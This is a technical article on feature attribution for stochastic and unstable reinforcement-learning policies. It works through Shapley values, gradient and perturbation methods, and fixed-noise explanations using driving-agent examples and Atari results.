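# Feature attributions for random and unstable policies in reinforcement learning

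## Policies, random actions and feature attributions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, uses numerical rewards to learn which actions work well. It has produced programs that play video games and control robots, and developers now use it to train language models. What the agent has learned is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, where nobody can read it directly. One common way to study it is a feature attribution, a set of numbers that give how much each part of the agent's input contributed to a chosen output. When an agent brakes a car, for example, the numbers might show how much the car's speed and the gap to the vehicle in front each contributed to that action.

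Several of the best-known methods for computing feature attributions came from work on classifiers, as Saulières notes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A trained classifier normally gives the same output for the same input, but many reinforcement-learning agents draw their actions at random from probabilities that the network computes, and some keep learning for as long as they run, so the network itself changes. Random actions and continued learning can make an attribution noisy or short-lived, but they don't have to. As long as the weights don't change, the probabilities are a fixed function of the input, and a method can explain them without drawing any actions.

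### States, returns and policies

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state and issues a reward. A state consists of features, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, the values that the agent observes, and an attribution divides its credit among them. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come,

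$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a driverless vehicle that finds its way through a city by road signs. Each sign shows a direction and a distance, which are the two features of the state. The state is (right, 10 miles) at the first junction and (left, 2 miles) at the second. Each turn gives a reward of −1, and arrival gives a reward of 10. A vehicle that follows the signs makes two turns, so its undiscounted return from the first junction is −1 − 1 + 10 = 8.

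A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy maps each state to one action. A stochastic policy maps each state to a probability distribution over actions, $\pi(a \mid s)$. In a separate step called action sampling, the agent randomly draws one action from this distribution and carries it out. Because this makes the return vary between attempts, training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average.

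### Softmax and Gaussian policies

Where the agent has a short menu of actions, the network usually gives each action a score $z_a(s)$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_a(s)/\tau)}{\sum_{b} \exp(z_b(s)/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly probability is spread across the actions. Near zero, almost all the probability goes to the action with the top score, and at high temperatures the actions become about equally likely. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two actions, a temperature of 1 and estimated rewards as the scores. Estimates of 4 and 6 give probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, while estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 give 0.45 and 0.55.

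Murphy compares this with a cruder rule, epsilon-greedy, under which the agent usually takes the action with the best estimate but picks any action at random a small fraction of the time. If that fraction is 10 per cent, the better of two actions always has probability 0.95, however small the difference between their estimates. When the estimates move from 4.9 and 5.1 to 5.05 and 4.95, the first action's probability jumps from 0.05 to 0.95. Under the softmax, it moves from 0.45 to 0.53. An attribution computed for these probabilities will reflect the abrupt change under epsilon-greedy and the gradual change under the softmax, although both policies are random.

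For continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, the common choice is a Gaussian policy:

$$a \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu(s), \sigma^2).$$

The network computes the mean $\mu(s)$, and the agent draws its action from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation $\sigma$. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses about the simplest version, in which the mean is a weighted sum of the features, $\theta^{\top}s$. The random deviation can easily be larger than the mean. With a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, roughly one draw in three is negative, so the agent pushes the joint in the opposite direction from the mean action.

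Policy entropy measures how spread out the action probabilities are in a given state:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

With two actions and natural logarithms, entropy is 0 when one action is certain, about 0.20 for a 95–5 split, and a maximum of 0.69 for an even split. For a Gaussian policy, the corresponding quantity depends on $\sigma$ but not on the mean. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) applies the discrete formula to language models, where each action is the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word. Entropy is calculated for each state separately, so an agent can be nearly certain at one junction and undecided at the next.

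### Why training uses randomness, and what convergence means

An agent that always takes the action with the best current estimate never learns whether its estimates of the other actions are wrong. It has to sometimes try actions that look worse, and the simplest way to do this is to choose some actions at random. The agent therefore faces a trade-off between trying other actions to improve its estimates (exploration) and taking the action that currently looks best (exploitation).

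Many training methods go further and pay the agent for being random, through an entropy bonus. In the form that Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, present, training maximises

$$V_\tau^\pi(s) = V^\pi(s) + \frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s'))\big],$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the ordinary expected return from state $s$, the average runs over the states that the agent goes on to visit, and $\tau$ now sets the size of the bonus. The bonus changes where training ends up. Without it, the models that Chi and colleagues treat always have at least one deterministic policy that is best in every state, and randomness is scaffolding that a developer could take down afterwards. With it, the best policy is itself a softmax, $\pi_\tau^\star(a \mid s) \propto \exp(Q_\tau^\star(s,a)/\tau)$, where $Q_\tau^\star(s,a)$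 is the best achievable return, later bonuses included, after action $a$ in state $s$. The price in ordinary return is at most $\tau \log A/(1-\gamma)$ for $A$ actions. For four actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus weight of 0.01, that comes to about 1.4 on a scale that runs to 100.

Training can also make a policy less random. Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the network's weights to raise expected return, and Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) show in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that many of these algorithms reduce the policy's entropy during training, which leaves it less and less able to explore.

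A policy has converged when further training updates no longer change it appreciably. Convergence is separate from randomness, since a converged policy can be highly random and one that never converges can be deterministic at every moment. Chi and colleagues give a theorem showing that, for one policy-gradient method with an entropy bonus, the gap to the best value shrinks by a constant factor with each update. Such guarantees cover idealised cases with a finite number of states and exact updates, but not neural networks that learn from sampled experience.

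Theorems of this kind bound the value of the policy, but the policy can keep changing after its value has stabilized. At the vehicle's first junction, the left and right routes to the destination are equally long, so the return is 8 either way. The probability of turning right could therefore drift anywhere between 0 and 1 without changing the expected return, and any attribution for that probability would drift with it. An entropy bonus removes this freedom by making the best policy unique.

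A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy at one point in training, and a training run is one complete training of an agent from one random seed.

### Three families of attribution

Every feature attribution divides the value of a target output $f(s)$ among the features. For an agent, the target could be the sampled action, an action's probability, the mean action or the expected return. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan et al., 2026) groups the common attribution methods into gradient-based, perturbation-based and game-theoretic ones.

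Gradient methods measure how fast the target changes as one feature changes slightly:

$$\phi_i(s) = \frac{\partial f(s)}{\partial s_i}.$$

For a one-layer model $f(\mathbf{x}) = H(\langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{x} \rangle)$, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) derives the attribution $H'(\langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{x} \rangle)\,\mathbf{w}$, which is each feature's weight times the local slope of $H$. The attribution's sensitivity to changes in the input depends on the size of the weights and on how sharply $H$ bends. For the mean of the linear Gaussian policy above, the formula gives the weight $\theta_i$ in every state and for any value of $\sigma$, so the gradient attribution contains no noise even if the agent acts very erratically.

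Perturbation methods alter a feature and record how far the output shifts. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) summarises the usual version for agents as

$$\phi_i(s) \propto \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\lVert \pi(s) - \pi(s') \rVert_2\big],$$

where the $s'$ are copies of $s$ with feature $i$ altered. If blurring one part of a screen moves two action probabilities from (0.12, 0.88) to (0.45, 0.55), the distance is 0.47. The number has no sign, so it gives the size of an influence and leaves open which action gained.

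The game-theoretic family rests on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players. A characteristic function $v(C)$ states what the output would be if the agent knew only the features in the set $C$. With $\mathcal{F}$ for the full set of $n$ features, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq \mathcal{F} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big].$$

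The fraction comes from counting the orders in which the features can be revealed one at a time. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in the output when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each, a third holds 2, and a vote needs a simple majority. Any two parties can carry a vote and no party can do so alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third, even the party with 2 seats.

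Shapley values are the only division that satisfies four axioms, which Beechey and colleagues restate for action probabilities:

- *Efficiency.* The credits add up to $v(\mathcal{F}) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between knowing every feature and knowing none.
- *Linearity.* If an agent follows one policy with probability $\alpha$ and another with probability $1-\alpha$, a feature's credit is the same weighted mix of its credits under the two.
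- *Symmetry.* Two features that always add the same amount get the same credit.
- *Nullity.* A feature that never adds anything gets zero.

The axioms determine the division for a given $v$, but not which $v$ to use. For example, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) defines one characteristic function for the action of a deterministic policy and another for the action probabilities of a stochastic policy.

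### One junction, two agents

Back at the first junction, the sign reads "right, 10 miles", and the target is the probability of turning right. Beechey and colleagues imagine two agents. Agent A follows the arrow if it can see it and otherwise turns at random. Agent B turns right if it sees either a right arrow or the figure of 10 miles, and otherwise turns at random. That fixes the characteristic function for each:

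| What the agent can see | Agent A: probability of right | Agent B: probability of right |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 1 | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With two features there are two orders. For Agent A, revealing the direction first lifts the probability from 0.5 to 1, and the distance then adds nothing. Revealing the distance first leaves it at 0.5, and the direction then adds 0.5. Direction contributes 0.5 in both orders and distance 0 in both, so

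$$\phi_{\text{direction}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-0.5)+(1-0.5)\big] = 0.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{distance}} = 0.$$

For Agent B, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average credit of 0.25. The credits for turning left are the same numbers with a minus sign, since whatever makes a right turn more likely makes a left turn less likely.

Both agents turn right with certainty, but each agent's credits sum to 0.5 because Shapley values divide the difference between that certainty and a baseline, here the 0.5 probability that an agent turns right when it sees nothing. The two agents behave identically when they see the whole sign, so their attributions differ only because of what they would do with part of it hidden. Both act at random in some of those cases, but the calculation is still exact because it uses the probability 0.5 instead of sampling actions.

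Beechey and colleagues stipulated the behaviour when the sign is half hidden. A trained network has no such rule and needs a value for every input, so in practice an analyst fills in the hidden features from background data, a sample of states. Beechey and colleagues' own framework, SVERL, takes that sample from the states that the agent visits. A full calculation also needs $v$ for every subset of features, which means 4 values at this junction and 65,536 for the 16 features into which Qian and colleagues compress an Atari game screen. Analysts of larger problems therefore sample a limited number of orders.

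### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

An attribution can be good in different ways, which the literature has often conflated. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on distinguishing faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, from plausibility, the degree to which it convinces a person.

Suppose an attribution gives the arrow and the distance equal credit for Agent A's right turn. This is plausible, since a human driver might well use both, but it is unfaithful because Agent A ignores the distance. Changing the sign to a left arrow and 10 miles would reveal the error, because Agent A would turn left, whereas Agent B would turn right. Now suppose a third agent had learned to turn right whenever the sign reads 10 miles, whatever the arrow shows. An attribution that gave distance all the credit for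 that turn would be faithful, but most drivers would find it absurd.

For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They add that an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and that faithfulness is a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something. Faithfulness generally can't be measured directly either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

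Explanation stability is how little an attribution changes when someone recomputes it or when the policy changes slightly. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reviews a narrower notion used in much of the literature, that similar inputs should get similar explanations. Sengupta and colleagues widen this notion to cover successive checkpoints, retraining from new seeds and shifts in the data. They score reliability as $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between an attribution and its counterparts after small changes of this kind. A score of 1 means the attribution did not change.

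If the vehicle changed from Agent A to Agent B between two checkpoints, its attribution for "right" would go from (0.5, 0) to (0.25, 0.25). The straight-line distance between these is 0.35 and the stability score is 0.74, a visible loss of stability. Yet both attributions are correct for their agents, and the vehicle still makes the same turns on the actual route. High stability can also mislead, since a method that returned (0.5, 0) for every agent would score a perfect 1 and be wrong about Agent B. Some real methods have come close to this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites the finding of Adebayo and colleagues (2018) that some methods give the same output even after a researcher has randomised the model's weights. Sengupta and colleagues therefore offer their score as a complement to tests of faithfulness.

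### Where randomness enters

Randomness can enter at five places between the start of training and a finished attribution. One is the training run. Two runs from different seeds could produce Agent A and Agent B, which take the same turns on the route but have different credits. Murphy warns that reinforcement-learning experiments in general can have very high variance. The stage of training also matters within a single run, because early and late checkpoints hold different policies, often with different entropies.

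The states an agent visits affect its feature attributions through the characteristic function. In Beechey and colleagues' construction, the value for an agent that knows nothing about its state is its average action probability over the steady-state distribution, which is how often an agent with that policy is in each state. Random actions affect which states the agent visits. If a vehicle starts to wander into other streets, the baseline can therefore shift and change the attributions at the first junction, even if the policy at that junction has not changed.

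The drawn action affects an attribution only when the target depends on the draw. If an analyst explains the turn a vehicle took, the target may be a right turn on one attempt and a left turn on the next, even with the same state and policy. The probability of a right turn is the same on both attempts, so its explanation is too.

Finally, the explanation method can add its own noise even when the policy is deterministic. For Agent B, one random order gives the direction a credit of either 0.5 or 0, and the average credit over 100 random orders still has a standard error of 0.025 around the true value of 0.25. For Agent A, every order gives a credit of 0.5, so one order is enough.

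## What is being explained when the action is random

If a stochastic policy's weights are fixed, all the randomness in its behavior in a given state comes from sampling an action from the distribution the network computes. Anyone explaining an agent's action has to decide whether the explanation should cover this sampling step. The same feature can receive all of the credit or none, depending on that choice.

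### How much of the variation features can explain

For a Gaussian policy, the calculation and the draw fit in one line:

$$a = \mu(s) + \sigma(s)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The network computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the noise $\varepsilon$ doesn't depend on the state. Suppose a driverless vehicle steers this way and observes two features: its offset from the centre of the lane ($x = \pm 1$ metre) and the visibility (clear or fog). The mean steering is $-0.2x$, back towards the centre. The standard deviation is 0.1 in clear weather and 0.5 in fog. All four combinations of offset and visibility are equally common.

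The law of total variance splits the variation in the vehicle's steering into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mu(S)\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma^2(S)\big].$$

The first part is 0.04 and the second is 0.13, the average of 0.01 and 0.25. About 24 per cent of the variation comes from differences in the mean between states. The other 76 per cent comes from the draws, and no feature can explain it, because the vehicle would steer differently on two visits to the same state. The features do affect how much the draws vary, since their variance is 25 times larger in fog than in clear weather.

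The same split works for a discrete action. If a right turn counts as 1 and any other action as 0, and $p(s)$ is the probability of a right turn in state $s$, the variance is $\mathrm{Var}(p(S)) + \mathbb{E}[p(S)(1-p(S))]$. When $p$ is 0.9 in half the states and 0.1 in the rest, the two parts are 0.16 and 0.09, so the state accounts for 64 per cent of the variance.

Engineers met this problem earlier with stochastic simulators, such as epidemic models that give a different output each time they run on the same input. Zhu and Sudret (2020), in *Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models*, use the toy example $Y = X_1 + X_2 Z$, in which all three variables are independent standard normals and $Z$ is the internal noise. $X_1$ sets the mean and $X_2$ sets the spread. They calculate the share of the variance that each input explains on its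 own:

| What the analyst explains | Share for $X_1$ | Share for $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| The output, with noise as one more input | 0.5 | 0 |
| The mean output | 1 | 0 |
| The variance of the output | 0 | 1 |
| The output with the noise fixed at $z$ | $1/(1+z^2)$ | $z^2/(1+z^2)$ |

In the first row, the missing half comes from the interaction between $X_2$ and the noise. In the last row, $X_1$ accounts for 100 per cent if the noise is 0, and $X_2$ accounts for 80 per cent if the noise is 2. These shares describe variation over all inputs, whereas a feature attribution usually concerns one state, but the choice of target matters in the same way. Zhu and Sudret conclude that no single index can show which input has the strongest effect, and that the analyst must ask a more precise question.

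### The drawn action

The most natural target is the action the agent took. An accident investigator, for example, would want to know why the vehicle turned left at that moment. But the action depends partly on a random draw, which is a problem for methods that change or hide a feature and compare the outputs. If the policy draws a new action each time, the output can change even when the feature has no effect.

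*Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) calculates how often an irrelevant feature appears to change the action when there are two possible outcomes. If one outcome always has probability $\pi$, two independent draws differ with probability $2\pi(1-\pi)$. The feature therefore appears to change the action half the time for an even split, and 21 per cent of the time for a split of 0.88 to 0.12. Averaging signed differences over many draws removes the error, but the average only estimates a change in probability that the network could have supplied directly.

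Discrete actions bring a second difficulty. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) gave a first version of their framework in which the characteristic function averages the policy's actions over states that match the known features. They point out that this function is invalid for discrete actions, because adding such actions together is meaningless. For example, if a game uses 0 for left, 1 for fire and 2 for right, averaging left and right gives fire.

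Random draws can also distort an explanation indirectly. The ReShap method records the action the policy chooses in each state and trains a simpler, interpretable policy on these state-action pairs. If the policy samples its actions, two visits to the same state can produce conflicting labels even though the action probabilities are identical.

### Probabilities and log-probabilities

The probability of an action is free of these problems. It answers a different question: what made this action more or less likely than it usually is? This is the target of SVERL's game for discrete actions. With $S$ for a random state that the agent visits, the characteristic function for action $a$ in state $s$ is

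$$\tilde{\pi}^a_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\big],$$

the average probability of $a$ over the visited states that share the known features $C$. Beechey and colleagues justify this choice with a proof that, of all policies that see only the features in $C$, the one with these averages is closest to the original in mean squared error. The credits add up to the gap between $\pi(s,a)$ and the agent's average probability of taking $a$. A later paper on computing the values for larger problems, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), keeps the same target.

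A probability can't explain a single event. Suppose the vehicle turns left when the policy gave left a probability of 0.12, compared with its usual 0.5. The credits for left sum to −0.38, so on balance they describe what made the turn unlikely. That describes the policy correctly, but the investigator wanted to know why the vehicle turned left, and part of the reason is that the random number generator drew an unlikely number.

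Some analysts use the log-probability, which measures relative changes. Gradient attributions for the probability and the log-probability differ only by a common factor, because $\partial \log \pi / \partial s_i = (\partial \pi / \partial s_i)/\pi$. They rank the features of a given state identically, but for an action with probability 0.01 the log-probability gives numbers 100 times larger. Shapley values for the two targets don't generally differ by a common factor, and they can rank features differently. Shapley values for the log-probability can also be undefined, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. For example, Agent A from the first junction never turns left when it sees a right arrow, so the log-probability of a left turn can't be divided into finite credits for the features.

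There is also a trap in explaining the log-probability of whichever action the agent drew. For any discrete policy,

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial s_i} = \frac{\partial}{\partial s_i}\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. A tool that draws actions, computes this gradient for each and averages the results will therefore approach zero for every feature, however sensitive the policy is. Averaging the squared gradients avoids the cancellation but loses the signs.

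The same thing happens with continuous actions, except that the attribution uses a probability density because any exact action has probability zero. For a Gaussian policy with constant $\sigma$, the gradient of the log-density at the drawn action $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ is $(\varepsilon/\sigma)\,\partial\mu/\partial s_i$. A feature's credit therefore changes sign depending on whether the drawn action is above or below the mean, even though the feature affects the policy in the same way in both cases.

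### The mean action, and the credit it leaves out

SVERL's game for continuous actions therefore drops probabilities and explains the mean action, which shows where the agent aims. The characteristic function has the same form as before:

$$\tilde{\mu}_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big].$$

In the steering example, when $x = 1$ and there is fog, the mean action is −0.2, and its average over all states is 0. Revealing the offset moves the mean from 0 to −0.2, and revealing the fog never moves it, so the offset gets a credit of −0.2 and fog gets 0.

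Yet fog makes the vehicle's steering five times more erratic, which a safety engineer would probably want to know first. The zero is correct for the quantity that the game attributes. Beechey and colleagues state the theory for a Gaussian whose variance is the same in every state, so no feature can affect the spread. The problem arises when someone applies the game to a network that also outputs $\sigma(s)$. Beechey and colleagues give no worked example for continuous actions, because one would require estimating how often the agent visits each part of a continuous state space.

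Keeping the variance fixed also leaves some uncertainty out of the explanation. When the vehicle's offset is hidden from the policy, averaging the policy over the states the vehicle might be in gives a mixture of corrections to the left and to the right. The variance of this mixture exceeds the original variance by the variance of $\mu$ over those states. SVERL's reduced policy steers straight ahead on average but keeps the original variance.

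A simple remedy is to compute a second attribution with $\sigma$ as the target. Here $\sigma$ averages 0.3 and is 0.5 in fog, so fog gets a credit of 0.2 and the offset gets 0. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) describes the same approach for simulators, using a separate sensitivity analysis of the variance to show which inputs control the randomness. For discrete actions, the second target can be policy entropy. The first attribution is still needed to explain where the vehicle is heading, since the second explains only how reliably it will go there.

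### Holding the noise fixed

Another approach includes the random draw in the explanation but holds it fixed. If we write the action as $g(s, \varepsilon)$, where $s$ is the state and $\varepsilon$ is the draw, we can change a feature of $s$ and reuse the same $\varepsilon$. The explanation then concerns what the agent would have done with the same draw if the state had been different.

Franceschi and colleagues build a version of Shapley values on this idea. Each feature's attribution is a probability distribution over the changes it causes, instead of a single number. For a Gaussian output, revealing feature $i$ when the features in $C$ are already known changes the output by an amount with the distribution

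$$\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_{C \cup i} - \mu_C,\; (\sigma_{C \cup i} - \sigma_C)^2\big).$$

If clear weather is the reference value used when visibility is hidden, fog raises $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.5 and leaves the mean unchanged. Its attribution is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4. Fog now gets nonzero credit because it typically shifts the steering by about 0.4 in either direction. Franceschi and colleagues prove that the mean of such a distribution always equals the ordinary Shapley value for the mean output, which is why the ordinary value for fog was zero. The squared difference is the same whether the spread grew or shrank, so they propose recording that direction separately.

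Franceschi and colleagues use the Gumbel-max trick for discrete choices. The sampler adds an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to each score and picks the highest total, which reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. Holding these random numbers fixed makes it possible to calculate the probability that a feature flips the choice from one option to another. Ordinary Shapley values can miss such flips. Suppose an agent turns right if exactly one of two lights is on, and both are on. Revealing the first light raises the probability of turning right from 0 to 1 if the other is still hidden and treated as off, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if the other has already been revealed. These changes average to zero, so the light's Shapley value is zero even though it flips the action every time. In a test on a classifier of iris flowers, Franceschi and colleagues found that their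 scores and ordinary Shapley values ranked the features differently for around 80 per cent of the training examples. The top feature differed in about a third of those cases.

Fixed-noise explanations have a weakness, which is that many ways of turning noise into an action produce the same probabilities. Oberst and Sontag (2019) demonstrate this in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* with four outcomes, which can stand for four actions here. Their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 before a change to the input, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 after it. If the agent drew action 2 before the change, these probabilities don't determine which action it would have taken after the change with the same noise.

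One common sampler lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks a random point. If it lays them out in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the points that gave action 2 lie between 0.25 and 0.5. After the change, that interval belongs to action 3, so the agent would certainly have taken action 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the agent would certainly have taken action 4. For the Gumbel sampler, a direct calculation gives a 77 per cent chance that the agent would still have taken action 2 and a 23 per cent chance that it would have taken action 4. All three samplers draw every action with exactly the right probability, so observing the agent's actions cannot reveal which one it uses.

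The first answer looks wrong, since the change made action 3 less likely and left action 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag favour the Gumbel sampler because it rules out such switches by letting an outcome give way only to one whose probability was multiplied by a larger factor. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) adds that the Gumbel form is the only possible one if the choice follows a softmax and comes from independent noise added to each score. Those are assumptions about the mechanism, however, and Lorberbom and Maddison (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, prefer to choose it by a measurable criterion, such as the lowest variance in the resulting estimates.

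This choice can change Franceschi and colleagues' attributions even when the sampler gives the right probabilities, contrary to what they remark. For example, suppose an agent turns right with probability 0.5 whether or not a feature is visible. One sampler makes it turn right whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.5. Another does the same when the feature is visible, but makes it turn right when the number is above 0.5 if the feature is hidden. Both give the right probabilities, but for a given random number, hiding the feature never changes the action under the first sampler and always changes it under the second.

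Unlike with a patient or an economy, an analyst can read a software agent's sampling code and reuse its random seed. The resulting explanation is true of that program, but it may depend on the order in which a programmer listed the actions, which has nothing to do with what the agent learned. An analyst who gives a fixed-noise explanation of a discrete action should therefore state which sampler it assumes.

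### Making the agent deterministic

Many practitioners avoid the issue by switching off the randomness after training. The agent takes its most likely action, or the mean action if actions are continuous, and the analyst explains that action. The explanation is then about which option the policy ranks first. This is a sensible choice if the agent will also run this way when deployed.

An attribution for the most likely action is unstable when the top two actions have similar probabilities. Suppose right has probability 0.51 and left 0.49, and a feature adds its own value to the score of right relative to left. If the feature falls by 0.05, the probability of right falls to about 0.498. An attribution for the probability reflects this change of about 0.0125, while an attribution for the most likely action reflects a switch from right to left. If the probability of right had started at 0.9,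 the same disturbance would not have changed the most likely action. Gradient methods fail for this target because the most likely action is constant almost everywhere and jumps at the boundaries, so its gradient is either zero or undefined.

The other risk is that the analyst explains an agent that nobody deploys. Jang, Yang and Choi (2025), in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, measured how much the choice of rule matters for performance. They trained five agents on each of eight Atari games with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, which made 40 agents in total. Each agent then played 100 episodes under each of eleven rules for turning its scores into actions. One rule always took the top action. Five drew from a softmax at temperatures from 0.1 to 10. One used probabilities proportional to shifted scores, and four dropped the one or two least likely actions before drawing.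 The mean scores were as follows:

| Game | Top action | Softmax, temperature 1 | Best of the other ten rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,008 | 1,056 | 1,106 |
| Breakout | 153.8 | 205.2 | 242.0 |
| Enduro | 774.7 | 678.2 | 787.0 |
| Freeway | 21.4 | 22.0 | 22.1 |
| KungFuMaster | 22,803 | 13,740 | 31,318 |
| Boxing | 98.2 | 96.6 | 98.1 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 |
| Qbert | 3,894 | 2,405 | 3,778 |

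Always taking the top action was best in Boxing, Qbert and, by a hundredth of a point, Pong. Some randomness was best in the other five games, with a gain of 57 per cent in Breakout.

The count of five is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from comparing one deterministic rule with the best of ten others, and some of the margins are tiny. Freeway has only three actions, so dropping the two least likely leaves only the most likely one, and that rule should match the deterministic one. Yet it scored 22.03 against the deterministic rule's 21.41, a gap almost as large as the whole gain from randomness in that game. The margin in Enduro is 1.6 per cent. The results for Breakout and KungFuMaster are much harder to attribute to chance. But even in KungFuMaster, the best rule was a softmax at temperature 0.1, and the temperature of 1 used in training did far worse than always taking the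 most likely action.

Jang and colleagues measured scores and computed no attributions, but the effect of temperature on attributions is easy to derive. With two actions whose scores differ by 1, the slope of the top action's probability with respect to that difference is 0.197 at a temperature of 1, 0.210 at 0.5 and 0.0005 at 0.1. Gradient credits for the action's probability therefore shrink by a factor of about 430 between temperatures of 1 and 0.1, even though the network is the same. The analyst should use the rule and temperature that the agent will run with.

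At a temperature of 1, their Pong agents had an average policy entropy of 1.13, compared with 1.79 for a uniformly random choice among the six actions, but still scored 20.8 out of 21. Much of the randomness evidently made no difference to the game, probably because several of the joystick commands move the paddle in the same way. An explanation of why the agent preferred one of two equivalent commands would be accurate but useless. It would be better to explain the total probability of the commands that have the same effect.

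### When a random policy is the best one

In some tasks randomness is part of the solution, and removing it ruins the policy. One of two standard cases that Jang and colleagues mention is a game against an opponent who can learn. In rock-paper-scissors, any predictable player loses to someone who spots the pattern, and the equilibrium is to play each move with probability one third. If the policy does this in every state, every feature gets exactly zero credit for each move. This is the right explanation, because nothing the agent observes affects its choice. Forcing the agent to take its most probable action would make it always play the same move, such as rock, and the attribution would only explain how the tie was broken.

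The second case is hidden state. The guarantee that a deterministic policy can be best in every state assumes that the agent sees the whole state. Suppose the vehicle comes to two junctions with identical blank signs. The route continues to the right at one and to the left at the other, and a wrong turn leads around the block and back to the same junction. A vehicle that always turns right circles the block at the second junction forever. One that picks each direction with probability 0.5 always gets through, after an average of two attempts at each junction.

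Atari agents have a mild form of this problem, because a still image doesn't show how fast the ball is moving. Jang and colleagues suggest that randomness may help in some games for this reason, or because it helps the agent escape repetitive loops, but they didn't test this. Early evaluations of deep Q-networks, which learn the value of each action, kept a small share of random moves to stop the agent from getting stuck in such loops.

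The probability is again the most informative target at the blank signs. An attribution can show that the blank sign moved the probability of a right turn from, say, 0.9 to 0.5. It doesn't show whether this randomness is a good strategy or the result of too little training.

### Policies that turn noise into actions

Many recent robot policies have no simple formula for their action probabilities. A diffusion or flow-matching policy starts from a vector of random noise $w$ and refines it into an action over a series of steps, guided at each step by what the robot observes. The action is therefore a function $a = g(s, w)$. Developers use these models because they can represent several distinct ways of doing a task. For example, a robot might pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but a single Gaussian would have to centre its actions somewhere in between.

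For the same reason, the mean action is a poor target here. If half the noise vectors send the robot left and half send it right, the mean action sends it straight into the obstacle. The natural alternative is to hold the noise fixed, which is often easy. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (Patil, Biza and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual sampler for diffusion policies is deterministic once it has its starting noise, so $w$ is the only source of randomness. Other samplers add fresh noise during sampling, which an analyst would also have to fix.

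Patil and colleagues show how much this one vector can matter. They froze the weights of trained policies and replaced the fresh noise at each decision with a single constant vector, chosen by trial and error. This improved performance on 46 of 51 manipulation tasks, with gains in success rate of up to 79 percentage points in simulation. They also note that nearby noise vectors can lead to substantially different actions. In one task, where a robot has to steer past three rows of obstacles, different constant vectors sent it along different routes, so an attribution computed with one vector may describe only one of the robot's ways of doing the task.

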